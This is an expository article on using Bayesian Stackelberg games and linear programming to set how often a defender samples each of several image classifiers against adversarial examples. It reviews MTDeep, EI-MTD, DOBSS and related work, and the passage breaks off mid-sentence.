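# Bayesian games for choosing how a defender randomises among models

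## Why a defender would randomise among models

Randomised model selection is a way to protect a machine-learning service against people who alter their inputs to make it give wrong answers. The operator trains several models for the same task and picks one at random for each input, so an input prepared against one model may go to another. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The operator has to decide how often to use each model, and using them equally is often a poor choice. One line of work uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to set these frequencies. It treats the operator (the defender) and the sender of the input as the two players, and allows for the possibility that most senders are ordinary customers.

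### Adversarial examples and transfer

Image classifiers can score very well in ordinary tests and still fail on pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a given picture. They found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. When they added noise to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until the digits were hardly readable, a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes roughly sixteen times smaller, computed for a specific network, made that network misclassify every digit.

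Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much cheaper recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Training adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. For each pixel, the attacker computes whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

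$$\tilde z = z + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z J(z, y)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss. The method changes each pixel by at most ε, but a picture has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and their small effects add up because they all change the loss in the same direction. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the method raised the error rate on MNIST to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

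The gradient in that formula belongs to one model, so the attacker always crafts the example against a specific model. The attack transfers if the example also fools a different model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer as the share of examples crafted against one model that a second model also misclassifies. Transfer lets an attacker target a service without access to its internals, by training a substitute model on the same task, crafting examples against the substitute, and submitting them to the service. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that such an attacker relies partly on luck, because the transfer rate is not perfect. Randomised selection is meant to make every attacker depend on that luck, including one who has exact copies of all the models.

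How much randomising helps depends on the models. For some of the pairs that Szegedy and colleagues tested, attacks on one model rarely fooled the other. One pair was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its own input). Each misclassified all the pictures altered to fool it, but the autoencoder classifier misclassified only 2.7% of those altered to fool the other network, which in turn misclassified 6.6% of those altered to fool the autoencoder classifier. However, these figures are for the smallest alterations that fool the targeted model, and an attacker can make larger ones. For two networks trained on the same data, they measured transfer of 26.2% one way and 6.25% the other at the minimum distortion. When they raised the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 96%. More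 recently, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compared eight classifiers and found none with zero transfer. This is weak evidence on its own, because the paper's measure counts every error on the altered inputs, whether or not the attack caused it.

A fixed vote among the models does not do the same job as randomising, because the voting rule is itself a fixed classifier, which an attacker can study like any other. Papernot and colleagues took a majority vote of five models of different kinds and found that it was wrong on up to 44.14% of inputs crafted against just one of them.

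Randomised selection is based on moving target defence, a computer security strategy in which the defender keeps changing the system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Sengupta (2020), in *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings*, describes the purpose as taking away the attacker's advantage of reconnaissance, and splits the design into what to move, when to move it and how. For a set of classifiers, the "what" is the model in use, the "when" is every input, and the "how" is the probability $x_n$ of sampling each model $n$, which the defender chooses using game theory.

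### A game with two models

Take two models that are both perfect on unaltered pictures, and two attacks, each built for one of the models. Attack 1 makes model 1 fail on every picture and has no effect on model 2. Attack 2 does the reverse. The defender picks a model and the attacker picks an attack, neither seeing the other's pick. The defender's payoff is the accuracy under attack, $a_{n,u}$, the percentage of pictures altered by attack $u$ that model $n$ still gets right. The attacker's payoff is the fooling rate, $e_{n,u} = 100 - a_{n,u}$. A table with every combination of choices and the payoffs that follow is the game's normal form:

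| Payoffs (defender, attacker) | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 |
| Model 2 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 100, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. (Strictly the sum is constant; taking 50 off every payoff makes it zero and changes nobody's choice.)

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In this table, the best responses form a cycle. Attack 1 is the best response to model 1, model 2 to attack 1, attack 2 to model 2, and model 1 to attack 2. If a defender settles on one model and the attacker finds out which, the defender's accuracy is zero.

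The defender can escape the circle with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over the available choices. If the defender uses model 1 with probability $x_1$, attack 1 succeeds with probability $x_1$ and attack 2 with probability $1 - x_1$. An attacker who knows $x_1$ picks whichever is larger, so the defender keeps an accuracy of

$$100 \cdot \min(x_1,\; 1 - x_1).$$

If the defender chooses between the two models with 70:30 odds, an attacker who has copies of both and knows the probabilities fails 30% of the time. Even odds raise that to 50%, which is the most any choice of odds can achieve.

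A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In this game's equilibrium, each player chooses among their options with equal probability. The attacker has to randomise too, because a defender who noticed a preference for attack 1 would choose model 2 more often.

That concept assumes that the players move simultaneously, which fits an online service poorly because the operator deploys the system first and an attacker can probe it for weeks before attacking. A Stackelberg game models this order. A leader commits to a mixed strategy, and a follower observes it and then chooses a best response. The follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the next draw. An attacker who could see the draw would again face a single known model. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment and the follower's best response to it, with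 ties usually broken in the leader's favour.

In the two-model game, the defender's best commitment is the even draw, which gives 50% accuracy, the same as the Nash equilibrium. The commitment and Nash values are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but they can differ when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose an error by model 2 is worth only 50 to the attacker, while the defender minds both models' errors equally. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender uses model 1 a third of the time, the attacker picks evenly between the attacks, and accuracy is still 50%. If the defender instead commits to using model 1 slightly more than a third of the time, attack 1 becomes slightly better for the attacker. That attack fails whenever model 2 is drawn, so accuracy rises to almost 67%.

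### Users the service cannot tell apart

In the game so far, every input comes from an attacker. A real service also has customers, and it has to answer without knowing whether a customer or an attacker sent the picture. The defender therefore has to use the same probabilities for both. If it could tell them apart, it would give customers the most accurate model and randomise only for attackers.

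The economist John Harsanyi introduced a way to model the defender's uncertainty about who the user is. Chance moves first and gives the user a type, here legitimate or adversarial. The user knows their own type, but the defender knows only the probability α that the user is an adversary. Both players reason from the same α, which makes it a common prior. The defender can then maximise its average payoff over the two types, weighted by their probabilities. A game with types of this sort is a Bayesian game, and if the defender also commits to a strategy first, it is a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

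Types make no difference while both models are perfect on clean pictures, because customers do equally well under any draw. So let model 2 be worse: it classifies only 80% of unaltered pictures correctly, and also 80% of those altered by attack 1, which still has no effect on it. Everything else stays as it was. Customers now get an accuracy of $80 + 20x_1$. Attack 1 leaves $80(1 - x_1)$ and attack 2 leaves $100x_1$, and the attacker picks the lower. The defender's average is

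$$(1-\alpha)(80 + 20x_1) + \alpha \cdot \min\big(80(1-x_1),\; 100x_1\big).$$

The two attacks do equal damage at $x_1 = 4/9$. Below that point, increasing $x_1$ helps the defender against both types of user, so the defender always chooses an $x_1$ of at least 4/9. Above it, increasing $x_1$ helps customers but weakens the defence, and which effect is larger depends on α. The two effects are equal at α = 0.2.

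| Attacker share α | Model 1 always | Even draw | Model 1 four times in nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 88.9 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 85 | 84.4 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 65 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 44.4 |

If fewer than one user in five is an attacker, the defender should not randomise, because customers would lose more from the weaker model than randomising would save. If more than one in five is an attacker, the defender should randomise and use the *less* accurate model more often, five times in nine. Knocking out model 1 leaves the defender with an 80% accurate model, while knocking out model 2 leaves a perfect one. Attack 1 is therefore more damaging, so the defender reduces its success rate by using model 1 less often. Choosing the two models equally often is never better than these strategies and ties with them only at α = 0.2. These results assume that α is known, so someone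 has to supply its value.

### Where the approach came from

Randomising among classifiers goes back to spam filtering. Barreno and colleagues had only suggested placing the decision boundary at random, in a 2006 paper. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, analysed the idea using a two-player game that Dalvi and colleagues had set out in 2004. In their analysis, changing a message lowers the attacker's payoff, so randomness has a second benefit that the two-model game leaves out. In their example, a spammer gains 5 by getting a message past the filter. Changing the message enough to evade a lenient boundary loses the spammer 3, and evading a stricter one loses 6. A spammer who knows the lenient boundary is in force makes the smaller change and comes out 2 ahead. If the boundaries are equally likely and the spammer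 cannot tell which applies, the smaller change works half the time, so it gains 2.5 on average but loses 3. The larger change always works, but it gains 5 and loses 6. The spammer does best to leave the message alone, and the filter catches it even when the lenient boundary is in force.

Biggio and colleagues tested randomisation on SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. They computed 100 alternative sets of weights for the rules and had the filter pick one at random, with equal probability. The filter missed 0.97% of unmodified spam. It missed 19.55% when spammers knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when they knew all 100 sets but not which one had been drawn. The difference between the last two figures shows the value of hiding the draw, since the attacker knows everything else in both cases. However, the researchers only simulated the attacks by lowering the rules'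 scores directly, with an assumed level of effort for the spammer, and did not rewrite any messages. They also warn that too much randomness can lead the defender to pick a poor classifier, which would cancel the gain.

The Bayesian part came from web security. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) presented what they believed was the first model of moving target defence as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) applied it to a working web application that could run in either of two programming languages on either of two databases. An expert named three types of attacker and assigned each a probability, and a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities supplied the attacks and their severity.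 Choosing evenly among all four configurations gave the defender a score of −5, on a scale where 0 means no damage. The computed strategy scored −3.25 by dropping both configurations that used the MySQL database, which was exposed to the most powerful attacks, and choosing evenly between the other two.

All the types in that game were attackers. *Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta, 2017), a doctoral abstract, proposed applying the approach to classifiers, citing Biggio and colleagues, and gave the example of a cheque reader that mistakes a 1 for a 9 after someone adds a few dots. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) then developed the proposal for deep neural networks and made the legitimate customer one of the types, so that the same calculation covered both security and accuracy on clean inputs. It also found that choosing among the networks with equal probability can be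 less secure than using the best single network, because even a network that fails against nearly every attack receives an equal share of the inputs.

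## The players, their types and their payoffs

MTDeep's game has the same form as the two-model game above, with measured percentages in its cells. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) describe it in *Securing Deep Neural Nets against Adversarial Attacks with Moving Target Defense*, the first version of the MTDeep paper. The game uses six networks that had done well in the ImageNet competition, where classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

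The defender has one action per network, which is to use that network on the submitted picture. The other player is the user, who is either legitimate or an adversary. A legitimate user has a single action, submitting an unaltered picture. An adversary has one attack built for each network, because the researchers assume a strong adversary who knows which networks the defender holds. The adversary must choose one of these attacks, and cannot abstain or design a new attack against several networks at once.

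The attacks in the ImageNet game are universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes how a network classifies most of the pictures it is added to, so the attacker can prepare it in advance and use it on any picture. To build one, they go through 10,000 training pictures in turn. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change the network's classification, they add the smallest extra change that would, then limit the pattern so that it changes no pixel value by more than 10, in pictures whose largest pixel values are around 250.

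### The payoff tables

When the user is legitimate, the defender and the user both receive the clean accuracy $c_n$ of the network that answers. When the user is an adversary, the adversary receives the fooling rate $e_{n,u}$ and the defender receives what is left, $100 - e_{n,u}$. These are the payoffs that Sengupta and colleagues used, with the fooling rates in the last six columns:

| Network that answers | Clean accuracy | VGG-F attack | CaffeNet attack | GoogLeNet attack | VGG-16 attack | VGG-19 attack | ResNet-152 attack |
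|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.9 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 83.6 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 93.3 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| VGG-16 | 92.5 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 92.5 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 95.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 |

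The defender and the legitimate user want the same thing, but the user makes no decisions, so the user's payoff matters only through the defender's choice. The defender and the adversary have exactly opposed interests. Attacks that are equally good for the adversary therefore leave the defender with equal accuracy, so the usual convention of breaking ties in the leader's favour doesn't rely on the adversary's goodwill.

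One of two problems with the attack columns is that the row and column labels are swapped. Sengupta and colleagues took the numbers from a table by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in which the rows are the networks that the perturbations were built for and the columns are the networks tested. The swap doesn't affect the diagonal, but it changes other cells a lot. In the table above, the VGG-F attack fools VGG-16 on 63.4% of pictures. In the original measurements, that rate is 42.1%, and 63.4% is the rate at which the VGG-16 attack fools VGG-F.

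The swap also affects the solution. For a service that receives only attacks, Sengupta and colleagues computed a mix of 17.1% CaffeNet, 24.1% GoogLeNet, 40.1% VGG-19 and 18.7% ResNet-152, and reported that the best attack fools it 58% of the time. With the labels corrected, the VGG-19 attack fools the same mix about 64.7% of the time. A defender with the corrected table would choose a different mix, so this result does not mean that randomising fails on these networks.

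The other problem is that the original researchers counted a network as fooled whenever a perturbation changed its answer, even if that answer was already wrong. Subtracting the percentage of changed answers from 100 therefore does not give accuracy. Suppose a network gets eight of ten pictures right and an attack changes five of its answers. The subtraction gives 50%, but the true accuracy under attack could be as low as 30%, if all five answers had been right, or as high as 70%, if the attack corrected both errors. Such corrections must be rare with 1,000 categories, so the lower part of the range is more realistic and the defender's payoffs are probably too high.

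The published MTDeep paper adds a smaller game on the MNIST digits, with its own numbers. The defender has three networks of different designs, with clean accuracies of 99.1%, 98.3% and 98.7%. The adversary has three attacks, each of which applies the fast gradient sign method to one of the networks with ε = 0.3. The payoffs are calculated from 10,000 test digits. Which network is drawn matters little to customers in this game, because the best and worst are only 0.8 points apart on clean inputs. In the ImageNet game the gap is 11.9 points, so a defender who gives CaffeNet a large share of the inputs loses accuracy on clean inputs.

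### An adversary without copies of the models

MTDeep's adversary builds attacks directly on the defender's networks. A weaker and perhaps more common adversary can build them only on substitute models. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed a game around this adversary in *EI-MTD*, for services that run on small devices. Each of six devices holds one compact network, and a controller forwards each picture to one of them at random. The legitimate user is the same as in MTDeep, but the adversary's action is now to choose a substitute model on which to craft the altered pictures.

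In the experiments, the defender has six networks and the adversary has five substitutes, so the payoff table is six by five. Three substitutes each have the same design as one of the defender's networks, and two (ResNet-18 and VGG-13) match none of them, so some of the networks face no attack tailored to them. The defender's networks come in three pairs of siblings. When the adversary uses projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats many small gradient steps, examples crafted on ShuffleNetV2-1.0 fool the defender's network of that design 81.38% of the time, its smaller sibling 72.84% of the time, and the other four between 46.57% and 57.81% of the time. Switching between siblings therefore does little against this attack. Examples crafted on the two unmatched substitutes still fool the defender's networks about 43% to 61% of the time.

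The adversary finds a good substitute by trial. For a given picture, they submit one altered version per substitute, record which versions the service gets wrong, repeat this with more pictures, and keep the substitute with the highest success rate. Qian and colleagues argue that a random draw prevents the adversary from finding a proper substitute. I would not go that far on their evidence, because

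 their proof shows only that the success rate measured against the mix differs from the rate against one fixed network. Over many queries, the success rate of substitute $u$ settles at

$$\sum_n x_n\, e_{n,u},$$

which is exactly the payoff that the follower maximises in their own game. Patient trial therefore leads the adversary to the best response, without ever learning the probabilities $x_n$. The draw limits how well the best substitute works, but does not hide which one it is.

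Qian and colleagues also compiled a separate table for each of four attack algorithms. The adversary chooses only the substitute within a table, so a defender who solves one table assumes that the algorithm is known. An adversary who could choose both the algorithm and the substitute would have twenty columns to choose from.

### Two meanings of α

If the adversary responds to the probabilities with attack $u$, the defender's average payoff is

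$$(1-\alpha)\sum_n x_n c_n \;+\; \alpha \sum_n x_n a_{n,u}.$$

Sengupta and colleagues describe α both as the probability of an attack and as a measure of how much the defender cares about each type of user. In the second sense, they suggest a value near zero for a defender who wants to switch less. Defenders can choose how much weight to give each type of user, but not how often people attack.

The frequency and the weight are equal only if an error costs the defender the same whoever sent the picture. Suppose a share $f$ of inputs comes from adversaries, and an error under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. The correct weight is then

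$$\alpha = \frac{kf}{1 - f + kf}.$$

In the two-model game with the weaker second model, the defender should randomise only if α is above 0.2. If 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors are weighted equally, α is 0.01 and the defender should always use model 1. If an error under attack is weighted more than about 25 times as heavily as an ordinary one, α rises above 0.2 and the defender should randomise, even though attacks are still 1% of inputs.

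Once α is a weight, the payoff is no longer the share of inputs that the service classifies correctly. With attacks at 1% of inputs and a cost ratio of 99, α is 0.5. The defender uses model 1 four times in nine and has a weighted payoff of 66.7, but the service classifies 88.4% of its inputs correctly. Qian and colleagues avoid this confusion by using α only as a frequency. At α = 0.1, they test on 1,000 altered and 9,000 clean pictures, so their average is the accuracy on that mixture.

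Even as a frequency, α is the share of inputs that come from attackers, not the share of users who are attackers. If 1,000 customers send ten pictures each and one attacker sends 2,000, the attacker is about 0.1% of the users but sends a sixth of the inputs.

### A "repeated" game with one commitment

Sengupta and colleagues use an ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender commits to one set of probabilities, the adversary responds to it once, and the payoffs follow. They call the game repeated because the adversary can watch the defender for some time before attacking, but the calculation includes this only by assuming that the adversary responds to the true probabilities. In game theory, a repeated game usually means that the players meet repeatedly and can base each move on what happened before, which they don't do here.

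In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), two of the same researchers, point out that a single stage cannot properly represent switching costs, which depend on both the configuration the system is leaving and the one it moves to. It also cannot represent an attack that proceeds in steps. They replace the single stage with a set of states, each with its own payoffs and its own probabilities for the attacker types, and the players' moves affect which state comes next. In their web application, the state is the configuration currently running, so the defender can account for the downtime and delay of moving to another.

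Switching costs probably matter less for a classifier service that keeps all its models in memory. The missing steps matter more, because an attacker whose first picture fails can send it again. Sengupta and Kambhampati also recommend that a defender who can interact with real adversaries update the type probabilities based on what those adversaries do. In MTDeep, α stays fixed regardless of the traffic.

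### What the payoffs leave out

The payoff tables give every error the same weight, including confusion between two breeds of dog, although some errors do great harm, such as a car misreading a stop sign or a machine misreading a cheque. Attacks also produce some wrong answers far more often than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mapped the wrong answers that a universal perturbation produced in GoogLeNet and found that most categories ended up in a few dominant labels. Two networks with the same fooling rate could therefore expose the defender to very different losses, depending on what those labels are. The tables also overstate the gain to an adversary who needs one specific wrong answer, since they count any wrong answer as a success.

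The method still works if the defender fills the cells with costs instead of percentages. But the adversary's gains may then differ from the defender's losses, in which case ties are no longer always harmless.

The adversary in these tables also attacks for free. Biggio and colleagues' spammer, by contrast, lost something by changing a message, and randomising could make the change not worth the trouble. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, include such a cost in a different setting, where people alter their details to get a loan or a university place. The institution draws a new classifier for each decision, and an applicant with details $z$ chooses altered details $z'$ to maximise

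$$\mathbb{E}[f(z')] - \mathrm{cost}(z, z'),$$

where the decision $f$ is 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. As with the spammer, a random draw can make the alteration not worth its cost, here because different classifiers may call for different changes. MTDeep's payoffs cannot capture this deterrence, so they may understate what randomising achieves against attackers with real expenses.

The omission has the opposite effect for legitimate users. Their payoff is the average accuracy, which does not depend on whether they get the same answer twice. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. If both make the same errors on the same pictures, a user who resubmits a picture always gets the same answer. If they err on different pictures, the answer to one picture in five depends on which model is drawn, and with even odds, two submissions of such a picture disagree half the time. The payoff is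 90 in both cases. A defender who looks for models with different weaknesses, as the method encourages, may well get more of these disagreements.

A defender who randomises among classifiers may give different answers to the same input. This may be tolerable in a photo service, but it is harder to defend in lending, where one classifier may refuse an applicant whom another would have accepted on the same details. That applicant might reasonably object, and the payoff tables do not include the objection. Geary and Gouk, whose work the bank NatWest funded, acknowledge that existing regulations may limit the use of randomised classifiers in some areas, though they do not name any. They suggest that the regulations may need rethinking, partly because randomising could spare honest applicants from having to game the system.

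## Solving the game for the sampling probabilities

The defender wants the probabilities $x_n$ that give the highest average payoff after the adversary has responded to them. If $u^*(x)$ is the attack that fools the mix most often, the defender's problem is

$$\max_x\;\; (1-\alpha)\sum_n x_n c_n \;+\; \alpha \sum_n x_n\, a_{n,u^*(x)}.$$

Solving the game is complicated because $u^*$ depends on $x$. If the defender uses one network less often to weaken the attack built for it, a different attack may become the adversary's best choice. Sengupta and colleagues handle this with DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues published in *Playing Games for Security* (2008). They designed it for a setting in which guards randomise their patrols and robbers watch them before choosing a house. In 2008, Los Angeles International Airport was testing a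 scheduling system built on DOBSS.

### The mixed-integer programme

In a linear programme, the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers can solve even large ones quickly. A mixed-integer programme also has some unknowns that must be whole numbers, which can make it much slower to solve. In DOBSS, the whole numbers represent the adversary's choice: $q_u$ is 1 for the attack that the adversary uses and 0 for every other attack. For MTDeep's game, the programme is

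$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,q,\,v}\quad & \sum_n x_n\Big[(1-\alpha)\,c_n + \alpha\sum_u a_{n,u}\,q_u\Big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_n x_n = 1,\qquad x_n \ge 0,\\
& \sum_u q_u = 1,\qquad q_u \in \{0,1\},\\
& 0 \;\le\; v - \sum_n x_n\, e_{n,u} \;\le\; (1-q_u)\,M \quad\text{for every attack } u.
\end{aligned}
$$

(Sengupta and colleagues also include a choice variable for the legitimate user, but it always equals 1 because that user has only one action.)

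The first line of constraints makes the $x_n$ a probability distribution, and the second makes the adversary pick exactly one attack. The third makes that attack a best response. Its left-hand inequality requires $v$ to be at least as high as the fooling rate of every attack against the mix. For the chosen attack, $q_u$ is 1, so the right-hand side is zero and $v$ must equal that attack's fooling rate, which means no other attack can have a higher one. For the other attacks, the right-hand side is $M$, which is large enough that the right-hand inequality has no effect. Here 100 is enough, since fooling rates run from 0 to 100. Without the third line, the solution would have the adversary use the least harmful attack.

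The adversary cannot randomise in this programme, but this doesn't lower the fooling rate it can achieve. Once the defender has fixed $x$, each attack has a definite fooling rate. Randomising among attacks gives an average of those rates, which cannot exceed the highest one, so the best single attack does at least as well as any mixture.

Several attacks may tie for the highest rate. The solver maximises the defender's payoff over $q$ as well as $x$, so it picks whichever of the tied attacks is best for the defender. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when there is one type of follower, and a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium when there are several. Ties are common at the optimum, because the defender keeps shifting probability to weaken the strongest attack until another becomes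 equally strong. In MTDeep's ImageNet solution for α = 1, the attacks built for VGG-F, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 all fool the mix 58.1% of the time, going by the table as published, so the choice among them makes no difference to the defender.

The objective is still not linear, because it multiplies two unknowns, $x_n$ and $q_u$. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new unknown, $z_{n,u} = x_n q_u$. Only one $q_u$ is 1, so the column of $z$ for the chosen attack contains the defender's probabilities and the other columns contain zeros. With several types of follower, each type gets its own set of $z$ values, and a further constraint requires every set to give the same $x$, because the defender can't tell users apart.

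### One linear programme is enough

MTDeep's game can be solved without integer variables. This simplification follows directly from the payoffs that Sengupta and colleagues published, although they do not make it.

Since $e_{n,u} = 100 - a_{n,u}$, the attack that fools the mix most often is also the one that leaves the lowest accuracy. The clean accuracy does not depend on the attack. The defender's problem is therefore

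$$\max_x\; \min_u\; \sum_n x_n\, b_{n,u}, \qquad b_{n,u} = (1-\alpha)\,c_n + \alpha\, a_{n,u}.$$

This is the problem of a player in a zero-sum game with payoffs $b_{n,u}$, and the standard way to solve it is a linear programme:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,w}\quad & w\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w \le \sum_n x_n\, b_{n,u}\quad\text{for every attack } u,\\
& \sum_n x_n = 1,\qquad x_n \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
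$$

The unknown $w$ is the defender's payoff against the worst attack. The ImageNet game has seven unknowns, one for each network plus $w$. Each extra attack adds only one constraint, so a defender can easily include several attack algorithms.

Sengupta and colleagues describe their game as non-zero-sum, which is true only if one counts the payoff of the legitimate user, who makes no decisions. For the adversary, clean accuracy only adds an amount that depends on which network the defender samples, not on the attack. The adversary therefore ranks the attacks in the same order in both games, as long as α is above zero.

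Take the two-model game from earlier in which model 2 is only 80% accurate on clean pictures. At α = 0.5, the combined payoffs are:

| Combined payoff $b_{n,u}$ | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 40 |

Using model 1 with probability 4/9 gives the defender 66.7 against either attack, which matches the earlier result. At α = 0.1, the top row becomes 90 and 100, and the bottom row becomes 80 and 72. Model 1 is then better against both attacks, so the defender should always use it.

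The reduction implies that committing first gives the defender the same payoff as moving simultaneously, as in any zero-sum game. The defender can therefore use the same probabilities whether or not the adversary has had time to learn them.

The defender's guarantee also holds when the adversary doesn't choose the best attack. The value $w$ is a minimum over all the attacks in the table, so any of them leaves the defender with at least $w$, but the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the table. In games where the players' interests are not opposed, a follower's mistake can hurt the leader too.

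A third consequence is that the best mix can never do worse than the best single model, since using one model all the time is among the options. Sengupta and colleagues report that in an experiment with digit classifiers trained on altered pictures, MTDeep misclassified about 24% of inputs at α = 1, against 20% for the best single network. An optimal mix could not have the higher error rate. With their payoffs, the linear programme gives about 16%, while choosing among the three networks with equal probability gives 23.3%, so the 24% was probably meant to be the figure for equal probabilities.

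Linear programming theory also shows that the defender never needs more models than there are attacks, so one model is enough against a single known attack. In Qian and colleagues' game, the adversary has five substitute models, so the defender can reach the optimum with at most five of the six networks. The published ImageNet solution uses four networks, matching the four tied attacks.

The best mix changes in jumps as α changes. The defender can write the linear programme with α only in the objective, so the set of feasible solutions is the same for every α. An optimal solution always lies at one of that set's finitely many corners. Only two corners matter in the two-model game. At one, the defender always uses model 1, and at the other, the defender uses it with probability 4/9. A defender who is unsure whether α is 0.3 or 0.6 would use the same probabilities in either case.

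Qian and colleagues use the same programme as MTDeep but wrongly call its solution a "Bayes-Nash equilibrium". Paruchuri and colleagues designed DOBSS to find the best strategy to commit to, which they distinguish from a Nash or Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The solver also returns a single attack, which usually doesn't form a pair of mutual best responses with the defender's mix. In the two-model game at α = 0.5, for example, it might return attack 1, but if the adversary always used attack 1, the defender would do better to switch to model 2 and score 80. In a Nash equilibrium, the adversary has to use attack 1 two-thirds of the time and attack 2 otherwise. The mislabelling is harmless with MTDeep's payoffs, because the defender's probabilities and payoff are the same under both concepts, but it could mislead with other payoffs.

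### When committing first pays

Paruchuri and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with a game of two choices each, which they adapted from Conitzer and Sandholm. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column:

| Payoffs (leader, follower) | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader should choose a, which pays one more than b whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and chooses c, so the leader gets 2. A leader who can commit to b gets 3, because the follower then prefers d. Committing to an even mix of a and b also makes the follower choose d and gives the leader 3.5. The follower prefers d as long as the leader plays a less than two-thirds of the time, so the leader can get almost 3.67 by staying just below that threshold.

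The leader gains by making d attractive to the follower. In a zero-sum game the leader cannot gain this way, because anything that makes a response more attractive to the follower makes it worse for the leader. In Paruchuri and colleagues' experiments with randomly generated patrol games, the best Nash equilibrium was as good for the guard as the best commitment when there were two or three houses. With four houses, the equilibrium was almost 8% worse on average.

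A defender of classifiers has the same opportunity when the adversary incurs a penalty for attacking. In the earlier two-model game where both models are perfect on clean pictures, suppose every input comes from an attacker. Attack 1 now carries a penalty of 40, on the same scale as the fooling rate, while attack 2 carries none. If the defender uses model 1 with probability $x_1$, the attacker gains $100x_1 - 40$ from attack 1 and $100(1-x_1)$ from attack 2.

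A defender who ignores the cost of attack 1 uses each model half the time. The attacker then gains 50 from attack 2 and only 10 from attack 1, so the attacker chooses attack 2 and accuracy is 50%. The defender can do better by using model 1 almost 70% of the time, just below the point where attack 1 becomes worth its cost. The attacker still chooses attack 2, which now works only about 30% of the time, so accuracy rises to almost 70%. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender uses model 1 exactly 70% of the time, but the attacker splits evenly between the attacks and accuracy is only 50%.

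At exactly 70:30 the attacker is indifferent between attacks 1 and 2, but the defender's accuracy is 30% under attack 1 and 70% under attack 2. DOBSS would assume that the attacker picks attack 2. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* considers such favourable tie-breaking unlikely in real applications and also studies followers who break ties against the leader. The usual remedy is to move the probabilities slightly away from the tie, which barely reduces the defender's accuracy. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) study leaders who must learn how to commit, and assume a fixed order for breaking ties. The leader may then be unable to reach the exact optimum but can get as close to it as desired.

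Attack costs do not make the problem much harder to solve. For each attack, the defender can use a linear programme to find the best sampling probabilities for which that attack is the adversary's best response. The defender then keeps the best result across all attacks. The ImageNet game with costs added would need six small linear programmes. Conitzer and Sandholm described this method in 2006.

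### Attackers with different aims

Having several types of attacker does not break the single linear programme if each type's gain is the defender's loss. One type might have only cheap attacks while another has every attack in the table. Let $p_l$ be the probability of attacker type $l$ and $U_l$ the attacks it can use. The defender then maximises

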